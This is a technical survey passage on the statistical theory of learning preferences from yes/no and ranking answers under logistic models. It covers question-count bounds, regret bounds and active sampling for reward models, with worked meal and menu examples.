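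A person can give more than one bit at a time by ranking several things. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies users who state their priorities without being asked, for example by requesting a "cheap and clean hotel". The paper treats such a request as a ranking of the m most important of D objectives, such as price and cleanliness. Rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which the user picks the first objective with probability proportional to e raised to its weight, then picks the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. With two objectives and m = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

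After t rankings of average length m̄, the maximum likelihood estimate has an error of at most

C D √(log t/(m̄t))

with high probability, where C is a constant. Up to the logarithm, the error falls as one over the square root of m̄t, the total number of ranked items. Four times as many rankings halve the error, and so do rankings four times as long. The formula slightly overstates the value of complete rankings, because the last place is forced once the user has filled the others. With two objectives, ranking both gives no more information than naming the first.

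This result also has a burn-in. If each weight is at most B and the system plans for T rounds, the bound applies from round 2D(16e^(2B) + 8)² log T onwards. With five objectives and B = 1, this is about 160,000 log T, so the bound covers no rounds unless T is at least about 2.3 million.

The error is also measured after subtracting the average weight from each weight, because adding a constant to every weight leaves all ranking probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every utility was harmless for choices between options, but adding one to every weight can change which option is best. Suppose hotel A scores 0.5 for cheapness and 0.7 for cleanliness, while hotel B scores 0.9 and 0. A user with weights (3, 2) prefers A, by 2.9 to 2.7, and a user with weights (1, 0) prefers B, by 0.9 to 0.5. Both users rank the two objectives with identical probabilities, so no number of such rankings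 can distinguish them. Cao and colleagues therefore combine the rankings with utility scores that users give to the options they receive.

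## Proofs of how many questions are enough

Turning a confidence set into a limit on the number of questions also requires a rule for choosing questions and a rule for stopping. The methods in this section all use fixed confidence, which means the probability of a wrong report is at most δ. An upper bound on the query complexity is a number of questions that is enough for one method, while a lower bound is a number that every method needs.

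### What every method needs

Suppose a method finds a person's favourite meal with 95% reliability, whatever their preference vector. It has to report the curry for the person with θ* = (1.8, 2.4), and the wings for someone whose vector puts the wings slightly ahead. The method has to ask enough questions to tell these two people apart, because if they gave almost the same answers, it would fail at least one of them more than 5% of the time.

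The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one answer helps with this. If this person says yes with probability p and the other person with probability p′, the divergence is

p log(p/p′) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

This divergence is the average amount by which one of this person's answers raises the log-likelihood of θ* relative to that of the other vector. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier proved in a 2016 lemma that the expected sum of the divergences over the whole interview must be at least log(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 0.05.

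The lower bound depends on how well the best mix of questions can distinguish θ* from the rival vector that is hardest to tell from it. Jun and colleagues derive such a bound for finding the best option. In the meal pool, the best mix is 56% curry against roast chicken and 44% wings against stew. The hardest rival vector is (1.55, 0.22), which makes the curry and the wings equally good. Somebody with that vector would choose the curry over the chicken 75% of the time instead of 95.3%, and the wings over the stew 75% of the time instead of 50%. An answer to either question contributes 0.147 toward the required 2.12, so every method needs at least 2.12/0.147 = 14.5 questions on average.

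If the hardest rival vector is close to θ*, each divergence is about half the slope times the squared change in the utility difference, and the bound has a simpler form. Let q be the shares of the questions that go to each comparison vector, and let H(q) be the Fisher information matrix for one average question under those shares. For each rival option, let v be the favourite's feature vector minus the rival's. The lower bound is then about 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) times

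ρ_best = min over q of the max over rivals of vᵀH(q)⁻¹v / (v·θ*)².

The numerator is the variance of the estimated lead over a rival, for one question's worth of answers, and the denominator is the true lead squared. Choosing q to make a ratio like this small is called experimental design.

For the four meals, ρ_best is 5.0, with 70% of the questions on curry against chicken and 30% on wings against stew. There is no benefit in asking directly whether the curry beats the wings, because these two questions establish the curry's lead over both the wings and the stew. The simpler form gives 21 questions instead of 14.5, an overestimate that arises because the hardest rival vector is some distance from θ*.

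### RAGE-GLM: burn-in, design, elimination

Computing the best shares requires knowing θ*, so Jun and colleagues' RAGE-GLM alternates between estimating θ* and estimating the shares. It extends RAGE, an earlier algorithm for linear bandits, to yes/no answers.

The method starts with the burn-in that its confidence theorem requires. At this stage it has no estimate of the slopes, so it ignores them and picks the shares that minimise the largest zᵀV(q)⁻¹z, where V(q) is H(q) without the slopes. The resulting shares are known as a G-optimal design, and a classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the largest value is then exactly d. Assuming the smallest slope everywhere gives the length of the burn-in:

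3(1 + ω) κ d (d + log(6(2 + n)/δ)) log(2n(2 + n)/δ).

Here n is the number of available comparison vectors, and ω is a small allowance for rounding the shares to whole numbers of questions. The system requires an upper bound on κ, which amounts to a bound on the length of θ*.

After the burn-in, the method works in rounds. In round k, it computes the slopes from the previous estimate and chooses the shares that make its estimates of the utility differences between the remaining options as certain as possible. It then fixes a batch of questions large enough to estimate each difference to within 2^(−k). It estimates θ from this batch alone and removes every option whose estimated utility is at least 2^(−k) below the highest estimate. The tolerance halves each round, so the method removes clearly worse options early and concentrates later batches on options close to the best. It stops when one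 option remains, after about log₂(2/Δ) rounds.

Jun and colleagues prove that this option is the best one with probability greater than 1 − 3δ. Up to constants and a factor of log(1/Δ), the number of questions has a design term and a κ term:

ρ_best log(n/δ) + κ d (d + log(n/δ)) log(n/δ).

The design term contains the same ρ_best as the approximate lower bound, so the method is close to optimal for small gaps, apart from the logarithms. The method uses the actual slope of each question, whereas an earlier method by Kazerouni and Wein had a bound of order dnκ²/Δ². Keeping the burn-in's G-optimal shares throughout would give a bound of order dκ/Δ².

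The formula omits two smaller additions to the question count. Rounding adds a term of order d² log(1/Δ), and each round may need extra questions to keep the confidence theorem valid. The variant RAGE-GLM-2 avoids the extra questions by using the confidence set of Faury and colleagues. Its bound is better as δ tends to zero but can be worse when d or S is large.

For the meals, a 95% guarantee requires δ = 0.05/3. The pool has four distinct comparison vectors, because curry against wings has the same vector as stew against chicken, and curry against stew has the same vector as wings against chicken. The burn-in formula then gives about 10,000 questions. If the resulting estimate is accurate, one round of about 31,000 questions is enough to eliminate the other three meals. RAGE-GLM sets the size of each batch by formula, so the person would actually have to answer this many questions.

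The round's count of 31,000 questions is the product of five factors. The first is the largest variance for one question, 26.1. Halving the tolerance to 0.5 multiplies the count by 4, the confidence theorem multiplies it by 3.5², or 12.25, and a safety margin for using estimated slopes multiplies it by 3. The last factor is a logarithm of about 8. The proof needs all five factors, but together they make the method's question count almost 3,000 times the lower bound.

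### When large gaps do not help

The κ term grows exponentially with the length of θ*, and it doesn't shrink even when the best option is much better than the others. Jun and colleagues construct a family of problems in which no method can avoid this term.

The theorem applies to any number ε of at most ½ and any dimension d with dε² at least 12.2. For each such pair, there is a set of e^(ε²d/4) options, each with a feature vector of length 1, and an equally large set of possible preference vectors. Any method that succeeds with probability above 15/16 must ask, on average, at least a constant times e^(ε²d/4) questions for at least one of those preference vectors. This lower bound is proportional to the number of options, so knowing the features hardly helps.

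This can happen when a person dislikes every dish on a menu but one. Suppose the system asks "would you like this?" about one dish at a time. Almost every answer is no, whichever dish is the favourite, and the system learns very little about the other dishes from each no. It has to keep asking until it reaches the right dish. The menu can be long because a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to each other.

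The favourite on the same menu would be easy to find if the person gave numerical ratings with a fixed amount of noise. Two disliked dishes with utilities of −10 and −9 would get ratings that differ by 1 on average, and such differences help identify the favourite. With linear feedback of this kind, order d/Δ² questions are always enough. With yes/no answers that follow the logistic curve, the same difference is hard to detect, because the probability of a yes rises only from 0.005% to 0.012%.

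Jun and colleagues summarise the result as about e^d questions, but the exponent in the theorem is at most d/16. The smallest dimension the theorem covers is 49, where the family has 21 options. With 200 features, the family has about 268,000 options, while linear feedback would need on the order of 200 questions, because the gaps in this family do not shrink as d grows. In terms of κ, the lower bound is κ raised to the power (1 − ε)/(1 + 3ε). The bound is κ^0.2 when ε is ½, and it approaches κ only for small ε and very large d. The theorem therefore shows that the number of questions must grow exponentially in d at some rate, but it does not show that the burn-in of RAGE-GLM has the right length.

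The theorem is also limited to systems that can ask only about the vectors in the given set. Such a system asks about one dish at a time or compares each dish with a single reference dish. A system that can compare any two dishes has many more questions available. Two disliked dishes may be nearly tied, and answers to near-ties give the most information. The theorem does not settle whether a system with these extra questions can face equally hard problems.

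#### Why the limit of small δ hides the search

The KL lower bound does not capture this difficulty. For these problems it gives only order log(1/δ) questions, as Jun and colleagues show in a second bound for δ tending to zero. This is because it fixes one θ* and allows the method to divide its questions in the best shares for that θ*. In the menu example, those shares put many questions on the favourite dish, and a few yeses are enough to confirm it. The bound therefore includes the questions needed to confirm the favourite but not those needed to find it.

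Finding the best option takes roughly on the order of e^d questions, regardless of δ, and confirming it takes on the order of log(1/δ) more. Confirmation therefore needs more questions than the search only when δ is below about e^(−e^d). With 268,000 options, that threshold is a decimal with more than 116,000 zeros after the point. At δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, so nearly all the questions go to the search.

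Jun and colleagues therefore prove their result for a moderate δ and a family of preference vectors. They need the family because a method might ask about the right dish first by luck for any single θ*, but it cannot do so for every θ* in the family.

### Tracking the best shares

*Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (Ochoa Rivera and Tewari, 2025) studies the limit of small δ. Its method, Log-TS, is a track-and-stop algorithm. It estimates θ*, computes the best shares for that estimate and chooses questions to match them. It stops when the current estimate fits the answers sufficiently better than every vector that would change what it reports. The same method also works for other goals, such as finding the top m options or every option above a threshold.

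Log-TS uses forced questions about neglected directions throughout the run in place of a separate burn-in. Setting how many of these to ask requires knowing κ. The algorithm uses the approximate lower bound as its guide, with a correction for rival vectors that are not close to θ*.

To find the best option, Ochoa Rivera and Tewari aim for at most 2ρ_best (log(1/δ))² questions as δ tends to zero, while the lower bound grows only as log(1/δ). The extra logarithm comes from the confidence set of Faury and colleagues, which avoids κ but is wider by a factor that grows with log(1/δ). An older inequality would remove the extra logarithm but make the bound depend on κ again. At δ = 0.05 the extra factor is only about 3, but a guarantee for δ tending to zero does not establish how many questions the search takes at δ = 0.05.

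### UserAlign

UserAlign stops when no vector in its confidence set gives another response a score more than ε above the current favourite's. Until then, it asks the person to compare the favourite with the response that could outscore it by the most. Pădurean and colleagues report that the calculations for one question take about 0.13 seconds for 20 responses with 64 features.

The theorems apply to the version without the noise-free shortcut. By Theorem 1, the reported option is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from the stopping rule, because the set contains θ* at every round with that probability. The argument does not depend on how the system chooses its questions, so the guarantee would hold for any selection rule.

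The selection rule matters for Theorem 2, which bounds the stopping time. With K options in the pool, the system stops with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of questions of order ΩK² log(ΩK²), where

Ω = S²κ (d + log(1/δ)) / max(ε, Δ)².

The proof bounds how often the system can ask about one pair. Whenever it asks, the rival scores at least ε higher than the favourite under some vector in the set, while the favourite scores at least as high as the rival under the estimate θ̂. The score gaps under the two vectors therefore differ by at least ε. This difference is at most the radius of the set times √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and the square root is at most √(κ/N) after N answers about the pair. A difference of ε is therefore impossible once N reaches about κ × radius²/ε². Summing this bound over all K² ordered pairs gives the theorem.

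The gap Δ does not improve this bound, because Pădurean and colleagues define it here as the smallest signed utility difference over all ordered pairs. Each pair appears in both orders, so Δ is never positive, and ε alone determines the maximum.

#### The bound in numbers

With two features, S = 3, a pool of 20 meals, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a largest utility difference of 3, κ is about 22.1. Ω is then 9 × 22.1 × 5.0/0.25, or about 4,000, and ΩK² is about 1.6 million. The full proof gives the constant and the logarithm that the theorem's order notation omits, and including them raises the bound to about 640 million questions. A tighter intermediate inequality in the proof gives about 50 million. The pool has only 190 pairs, so even the tighter bound amounts to about 260,000 questions per pair.

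A method that ignores the features has a better guarantee. It asks about each of the 190 pairs 1,192 times, for a total of about 226,000 questions, and reports the meal whose lowest share of wins against any other meal is highest. By Hoeffding's inequality, all the observed shares are within 0.061 of the true probabilities with 95% confidence, which is accurate enough to ensure that the reported meal is within 0.5 of the best.

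UserAlign's bound is larger mainly because its proof also discards much of the information in the features. When bounding the number of answers needed for one pair, it drops every other pair's contribution to H, although all pairs share the same d weights. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool from linear bandits, limits how often questions in d dimensions can remain informative. Using it would replace K² with a multiple of d times a logarithm. The bound would then no longer depend on the size of the pool, and in this example it would fall from 50 million to about 9 million.

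The four-meal pool shows roughly how far the bound exceeds the number of questions the method would need. If the answers arrive in their expected proportions, then after roughly 650 questions the confidence set excludes every vector that puts another meal more than 0.5 ahead of the curry. Most of these questions compare the curry with the wings or the stew.

| Finding the curry among four meals with 95% confidence | Questions |
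|---|---|
| Lower bound for every method | 14.5 |
| UserAlign without the shortcut, rough estimate for ε = 0.5 | 650 |
| RAGE-GLM | 41,000 |
| Upper bound proved for UserAlign without the shortcut, ε = 0.5 | 1.7 million |

The lower bound applies to methods that must find the exact favourite, and allowing a tolerance of 0.5 would reduce it further. The estimate of 650 assumes typical answers, so it is not a guarantee.

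Theorem 2 proves that the interview ends and shows how the guarantee changes with the problem. Halving ε quadruples Ω, and doubling κ doubles it. The theorem cannot be used to predict the length of a typical interview or to show that UserAlign needs fewer questions than another method. Even a typical interview is long for a person. In the paper's simulations with 64 or more features and ε = 0.5, the version with the guarantee always reached the limit of 199 questions without stopping.

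### Getting every pair right

The design problem is different when a system must predict the preferred option in every pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study this problem for reward models, which score a language model's responses. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and their choices follow a logistic curve with one common θ*. Given a fixed list of comparison vectors, the system must report a vector θ̂ for which z·θ̂ has the same sign as z·θ* for every z on the list.

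Standard designs such as G-optimality try to make all the estimates about equally precise. Zhao and Jun object that this wastes questions. If the confidence interval for a utility difference runs from 1 to 4, it is wide, but the preferred option is already clear. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower and leaves the choice open. Precision should therefore go where the difference is close to zero, which leads to the quantity

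ρ* = min over q of the max over all z on the list of zᵀH(q)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)².

This is the formula for ρ_best with a different set of directions. ρ_best includes only the pairs that contain the favourite, while ρ* includes every pair on the list. For the four meals, ρ* is infinite because the wings and the stew are tied. Without the stew, ρ* is 6.0, and the best design divides the questions equally between curry against wings and wings against chicken. The system never has to ask about curry against chicken, because the answer follows from the other two comparisons.

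The algorithm resembles RAGE-GLM. It starts with a burn-in that uses a G-optimal design, then runs in rounds, halving the tolerance each time. After each round it drops the pairs whose estimated difference exceeds the tolerance, since their order is now clear, and designs the next batch for the pairs that remain.

The system then asks every question from the rounds again and computes its final estimate from the new answers alone. RAGE-GLM does not need this step because it reports only an option, whereas the system reports a single vector that has to be right about all the pairs, including those it dropped early. The confidence theorem would not cover an estimate that pooled the answers from all the rounds, because earlier answers influenced later questions. Asking the questions again solves this problem because the list is now fixed before the new answers arrive, but it doubles the number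 of questions after the burn-in.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of questions is at most a constant times the sum of three main terms, each multiplied by logarithms. One is ρ*. Another is κdγ, the cost of the burn-in, where γ is

64(d log 6 + log((2 + n)/δ)).

The remaining term is γ times the minimum over q of the largest zᵀH(q)⁻¹z over z. This term keeps the confidence theorem valid in every round. Zhao and Jun use a version of the theorem with a constant of 2.4 instead of 3.5, but that version's burn-in condition is at least 64 times as strict as the one in RAGE-GLM. For moderate gaps, these other terms can be far larger than ρ*.

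#### The matching lower bound

Zhao and Jun apply the KL argument to vectors that reverse at least one pair. For any shares q, they take the pair with the largest ratio in the definition of ρ* and change θ* just enough to reverse it, in the direction that the Fisher information makes hardest to detect. The KL divergence between two logistic answers is at most one eighth of the squared change in the utility difference, which limits how much the answers can reveal about this change. The result is that every method needs, on average, at least

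(8ρ*/κ) log(1/(2.4δ))

questions, where κ is the inverse slope at the largest utility difference on the list. The leading term of the upper bound therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to κ/8, besides constants and logarithms.

For a largest difference of 3 this factor is 2.8, so ρ* describes the difficulty well. For a difference of 5 it is 19, and for 10 it is about 2,750. The "constant" in the agreement "up to a constant" therefore grows exponentially as the person chooses more consistently. Part of this growth comes from the proof rather than the problem itself, because the proof uses the smallest slope on the list for every question. For the three meals without the stew, the formula gives 4.6 questions at δ = 0.05, while the KL bound computed directly gives 19.

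#### The greedy variant

The full algorithm solves an optimisation problem in every round. Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule that chooses one question at a time and needs neither a burn-in nor a value for κ. For each pair, the rule subtracts the absolute value of the estimated difference from the half-width of the confidence interval. The result is how much the half-width must still shrink before the interval excludes zero. The system asks about the pair with the largest result.

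Zhao and Jun compare this greedy rule with one that always picks the widest interval, on a problem where each question concerns a single feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a weight of 1 takes about one answer to settle and the small weight takes about 1/ε². The widest-interval rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so each of the d questions receives about 1/ε² answers before the rule can stop. The greedy rule stops asking a question once its answer is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε² answers in total. With ten features and a last weight of 0.1, the greedy rule needs about 110 answers and the widest-interval rule about 1,000.

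With the slopes, constants and logarithm from the proof included and δ = 0.05, the totals are much higher, about 64,000 and 710,000, but their ratio stays close to ten. The advantage depends on having a few near-ties among many clear preferences. If all ten weights were 0.1, both rules would need about 1,000 questions, ignoring constants.

This comparison is the only guarantee for the greedy rule, and its proof has a gap. The proof relies on the confidence theorem for fixed questions, but the rule chooses each question based on earlier answers. In this example, the gap can probably be repaired with another logarithm in the bound, because each question concerns a separate weight and its answers don't affect the estimates of the others. That repair doesn't work for a pool of meals, where one answer changes the estimates for many pairs at once.

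## Proofs for a fixed number of questions

When the person will answer only T questions, a method may have to stop before it is sure, so a guarantee has to bound the loss, measured as regret or simple regret.

Most of this theory concerns systems that show one option per round and receive a yes or no to a question such as "Would you like this?" or "Do you prefer this to X?", where X is the same in every round. The loss from an option is the probability of a yes to the best option minus the probability of a yes to this one. Measuring loss in probability and showing only one option per round both change how κ enters the bounds. The rates below omit constants and logarithms unless a formula shows them.

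### From κ√T to √(T/κ)

Most low-regret methods rely on optimism. In each round, the method adds a bonus to every option's estimated probability of a yes and shows the option with the highest total. The bonus must be at least as large as the estimation error, so any option shown is either good or uncertain. Faury and colleagues recall that the regret is then at most twice the sum of the bonuses for the options shown.

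Filippi and colleagues compute their bonus using the smallest slope of the logistic curve to turn answers into utilities, and the largest slope to turn utilities back into probabilities. This gives regret of order κd√T. Faury and colleagues object that the two slopes occur at different points of the curve. Where the curve is flat, a utility is hard to learn, but an error in it barely changes the probability of a yes. This matters in practice because κ is about 1,000 if one person in a thousand clicks on an item.

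Their first algorithm reduces the regret to order d√(κT), which Filippi and colleagues had conjectured. The second has regret of order d√T + κd². It relies on the two-part error bound for a predicted probability, in which κ multiplies only the part that shrinks quickly.

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020), which introduced the first likelihood-ratio confidence set, shows that a flat logistic curve can reduce regret. Its method, OFULog, searches the confidence set for the vector and option that together give the highest probability of a yes, then shows the person that option. The proof expands the logistic curve around each option shown, which splits the regret into two sums.

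In the first sum, each round contributes the slope at the option shown times the error in its utility. The elliptical potential lemma limits this sum to d times the square root of the sum of the slopes. In most rounds, a good method shows options close to the best one, where the slope is 1/κ_best. The slopes therefore add up to about T/κ_best, and the first sum is of order d√(T/κ_best). Replacing every slope by its maximum of ¼ would give d√T again.

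The second sum comes from the bend in the curve. It can add to the regret only at utilities below zero, where the curve gets steeper as utility rises. The options that add the most regret here are those with a large loss, to which the person would almost certainly answer no. If the pool contains K of them, the second sum is at most of order d² + dK, and in the worst case it is κd².

The table applies these rates to a pool with five features, where the best option has a utility of 3 and the worst has a utility of −3, so κ and κ_best are both 22. No method can lose more than about 9,000 over 10,000 rounds.

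| Rate | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| κd√T (Filippi and colleagues) | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| d√(κT) (Faury and colleagues, first algorithm) | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| d√T + κd² (Faury and colleagues, second algorithm) | 1,050 | 5,550 |
| d√(T/κ_best) + κd² (Abeille and colleagues, worst case) | 660 | 1,600 |

Abeille and colleagues also prove that the leading term d√(T/κ_best) is optimal when the options are all the vectors of length 1 and T is at least d²κ_best. A method with low regret has to show options close to the best one most of the time, so it learns little about the d − 1 directions at right angles to θ* and cannot distinguish θ* from nearby vectors that differ in those directions. Each of these vectors has a slightly different best option, so the method's regret is about d√(T/κ_best) for at least one of them. The theorem holds around every θ*, not just unusually difficult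 ones.

### A finite pool and √(dT)

The factor d in these rates comes from confidence sets that cover every direction at once. If each round offers only K options, covering K directions is enough, and the best possible rate falls to √(dT). Li et al. and Jun et al. aimed for this rate by sorting answers into groups so that no answer influences a later question in the same group. Their methods also start with random questions and assume that the options vary in every direction, which is false if, for example, every meal in the pool costs the same.

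*Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (Bae and Lee, 2026) removes this assumption. The difficulty is that the average slopes in the matrix G from the convergence proofs depend on every answer. The noise in an answer is therefore not independent of that answer's weight, even when the questions are fixed in advance. This is why Jun and colleagues needed a burn-in.

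The new algorithm, SupSplitLog, splits each group of answers in two. It computes a rough estimate θ̄ from one part, the pilot set. It then improves θ̄ with one step of Newton's method, the standard way to maximize a likelihood, using only the answers in the other set. The slopes in this step come from θ̄, which those answers did not influence, so their noise is again independent of its weights and Bernstein's inequality applies without a factor of √d. The algorithm puts a new answer in the pilot set if the pilot answers still leave that option's utility too uncertain, and in the other set otherwise.

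The regret is of order κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5, so the leading term again includes κ. The leading term is smaller than d√T only if d exceeds κ². Since κ is never below 4, this requires more than 16 features, and with κ = 22 it requires more than 484. For five features and κ = 22, the second term alone is about 127,000. The algorithm is therefore of most interest when feature vectors are long and people's answers are hard to predict. Bae and Lee also give a version that replaces d with a measure of how many directions the questions covered, which helps when many features move together. They leave improving the dependence on κ to future work.

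### Why some error must remain

A system that aims to minimize simple regret can show bad options without penalty, so the argument of Abeille and colleagues no longer applies. Liu and colleagues find a different limit, which comes from how little can be learned from the answers.

Suppose a restaurant builds set menus from d = 5 either/or choices, such as soup or salad, giving 32 possible menus. The system may ask only whether the person prefers a given menu to the same plain dish. All the menus are much better than the plain dish, so nearly every answer is yes. The person prefers one option in each choice, and each wrong option lowers a menu's utility by 2ε/d. The best menu has utility 3, which gives κ_best = 22, and the worst has utility 3 − 2ε.

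The menus are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, with one extra feature that raises every menu's utility by the same amount. The person's taste is also a corner, and the system has to find it. The proof has four steps. Its constants are calculated as if the slope were the same for all menus.

1. A wrong side costs 2ε/d in utility. Multiplying by the slope 1/κ_best gives a cost of 2ε/(dκ_best) in the probability of a yes.
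2. Take two people who differ in only one of the five choices. Their utilities for any menu differ by 2ε/d, so the KL divergence between their answers to one question is about half the slope times the square of this, or 2ε²/(κ_best d²). After T questions the total is T times as large, however the system picks its questions.
3. Set ε to ½d√(κ_best/T), which makes the total exactly ½. By Pinsker's inequality, which turns a KL divergence into a limit on how well any test can separate two cases, a guess about this choice is then wrong at least a quarter of the time. Assouad's lemma applies this to all d choices together, so the recommended menu has at least d/4 wrong sides on average over the possible tastes.
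4. With this ε, a wrong side costs 1/√(κ_best T), so the average loss is at least ¼ d/√(κ_best T).

For T = 1,000, d/√(κ_best T) is about 0.034, and the factor of ¼ reduces it to 0.008. So even after 1,000 questions, for some taste in the family, the recommended menu has on average a 94.5% chance of a yes, compared with 95.3% for the best menu.

Liu and colleagues state the result for T above Cκ_best d², where C is an unspecified constant and κ_best d² is 550 here. This condition keeps ε small enough that the slopes don't vary too much between menus. At T = 1,000, ε is 0.37 and the slope at the worst menu is nearly twice the slope at the best, so the figure of 0.008 is approximate.

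Regret bounds already gave a matching rate. If a method has regret d√(T/κ_best), recommending one of its T past options at random loses d/√(κ_best T) on average. The menu construction shows that being free to ask bad questions does not improve this rate in the worst case. This result does not apply to pools that also contain more informative options. A separate obstacle is that searching an awkward pool can take roughly e^d questions.

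### Utility or probability

In the bounds for fixed confidence, a large κ meant more questions, but here a large κ_best makes the remaining loss smaller. The two results agree when loss is measured in the same unit. When answers are nearly certain, the remaining error in utility grows like √κ_best. Converting this error to a probability multiplies it by the slope of the logistic function, 1/κ_best, so the loss in probability shrinks like 1/√κ_best.

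For five features and 10,000 questions, the rates are as follows.

| κ_best | Chance of a yes to the best option | Loss in utility, d√(κ_best/T) | Loss in probability, d/√(κ_best T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 22 | 95.3% | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| 150 | 99.3% | 0.61 | 0.004 |

A shop that cares only whether the customer buys can use the last column. The third column is closer to what matters to someone who has to eat the recommended meal, and by that measure it is harder to make good recommendations to a person who chooses more consistently.

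### MULOG and THATS

Liu and colleagues match the menu bound with an algorithm called MULOG. It always asks about the option whose probability of a yes is most uncertain relative to the noise in the answer. For an option with feature vector φ and a candidate vector θ, this uncertainty is

√(μ′(φ·θ)) × √(φᵀL⁻¹φ),

where μ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. MULOG takes the largest value over all options and all θ in its confidence set. The matrix L resembles H, but for each past question it uses the smallest slope that the confidence set allowed at the time. It may understate what the answers revealed, but it does not overstate it while the set contains θ*.

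The slope in this formula changes which questions the system asks. If it can ask only the curry–chicken and wings–stew questions, the rule of Shenfeld and colleagues assigns about 85% of the questions to curry–chicken, where the utility is harder to estimate. Weighting by the true slopes would split the questions equally, because the smaller slope for curry–chicken exactly cancels the extra uncertainty about the curry's utility.

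The proof depends on the largest uncertainty never rising from one round to the next. L only grows, and each new confidence set lies inside the previous one, so there is never a new way to be uncertain. The uncertainty after the last question is therefore at most the average over all T rounds, and the elliptical potential lemma limits that average to order √(d/T). The width of the confidence set contributes another √d, and the slope at the best option contributes 1/√κ_best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the simple regret is at most

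c d √(log(T/δ)/(κ_best T)) + P/(T^(3/4) √κ_best),

where c is a constant and P is a polynomial in d, κ, log T and log(1/δ).

The second term shrinks faster than the first by a factor of only T^(1/4), so asking sixteen times as many questions halves it relative to the first. If P contained a single factor of κ = 22, cancelling that factor would take about 234,000 questions. The theorem therefore establishes the rate for very long interviews but gives little information about an interview of 1,000 questions.

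MULOG's guarantee applies to the one option it recommends, whereas recommending a random past option gives a guarantee only on average. MULOG can also query poor but informative options, which a method that minimizes regret has to avoid.

Try Hard Thompson Sampling (THATS), the alternative that needs less computation, picks each question using a random vector instead of searching the confidence set. It draws the vector from a normal distribution with covariance L⁻¹ and asks about the option whose inner product with it, weighted by the square root of the estimated slope, has the largest absolute value. The squared inner product equals φᵀL⁻¹φ on average, so a single draw gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

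A random direction in d dimensions has an alignment of only about 1/√d with the most uncertain direction, so the leading term grows by a factor of √d, to d^(3/2)/√(κ_best T). Because the loss falls as 1/√T, offsetting that factor takes d times as many questions, or five times as many in the menu example, where d = 5. Liu and colleagues note that a better rate would need either several draws per round or assumptions about the shape of the pool.

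### Pairs of good options

The answers revealed so little because every menu beats the plain dish about 95% of the time. A system that can compare menus with each other can ask the person to choose between a menu and its opposite, which takes the other side of every choice. The two are close to a tie, where the slope of the logistic curve is about ¼, and a change in one of the person's five tastes moves the difference between them by twice as much as it moves the difference between a menu and the plain dish. Such a question gives about 20 times as much information about each taste as a comparison with the plain dish, so the lower bound for menus no longer applies.

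Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that this advantage is general. In their setting the system shows two options per round and incurs the average regret of the pair, measured in utility. Earlier methods for linear utilities had regret of order κd√T. Their algorithm, GINOP, achieves

d√T + κd³,

which matches a known lower bound of order d√T. They conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct observations of reward, since regret with numerical rewards also grows as d√T.

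GINOP chooses both options at once, maximizing the sum of their estimated utilities plus a bonus. Each vector in the confidence set gives a difference in utility between the two options, and the bonus is the gap between the largest and smallest of these differences. A meal paired with itself has a bonus of zero, so early on the algorithm tends to show two good meals that it cannot yet rank. As the bonuses shrink, it moves towards showing the curry twice.

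The proof first shows that the regret in each round is at most the bonus. It then has to deal with rounds in which the slope is well below ¼. The slope is that low only if the two options differ a lot in utility, and then the worse one is far below the best, so the round itself has high regret. If the total regret is R, this leads to an inequality of the form

R ≤ a + b√R,

with a of order d√T and b² of order κd³. Since b√R is at most R/2 + b²/2, it follows that R ≤ 2a + b². The flat part of the curve therefore affects only the second term, because a system with low regret rarely shows lopsided pairs.

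That second term is large for interviews with people. With five features and κ = 22, κd³ is 2,750, while the leading term, d√T, is only 158 after 1,000 rounds. The leading term exceeds the second after about 300,000 rounds. If differences in utility reach 10, κ is 22,000 and this takes about 300 billion rounds. The equivalence between preferences and direct rewards is therefore a long-run result. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also prove it for much wider classes of utility function.

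### When random questions fail

Near-ties help only if the system asks about them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on human choices between responses, developers commonly draw the prompts at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which random sampling fails. Annotators can compare only responses to the same prompt, and a method's loss is the most utility it loses on any prompt.

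There are N prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by log(N − 1). The comparison vector is (1, 0) for all prompts but one, and (−½, √3/2) for the odd prompt. Suppose N is 10,000 and the budget is 500 questions. With a probability of about 90%, the random draw misses the odd prompt and every answer favours the first response. The maximum likelihood estimate, with its length limited to that of θ*, then points along (1, 0). It wrongly predicts that the second response to the odd prompt is better, which gives a loss of log(9,999), or about 9.2.

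By contrast, a rule that asks about the most uncertain pair will ask about the odd prompt by its second question, because a first answer about an ordinary prompt reveals less about the other direction. With probability 99.98%, the rule gets one yes for each type of prompt, after which the estimate equals θ* exactly.

The example is extreme because the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts and the loss is for the worst prompt only. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is about 0.001, which a developer who cares about typical performance would hardly notice. For rare and important prompts, however, the worst case is the right measure.

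The method that Das and colleagues propose, Active Preference Optimization (APO), computes zᵀH⁻¹z for every pair of responses to every prompt and asks about the largest. At the end it averages its estimates from all rounds and chooses the best response to each prompt under that average. With high probability, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

S^(3/2) d √(κ/T).

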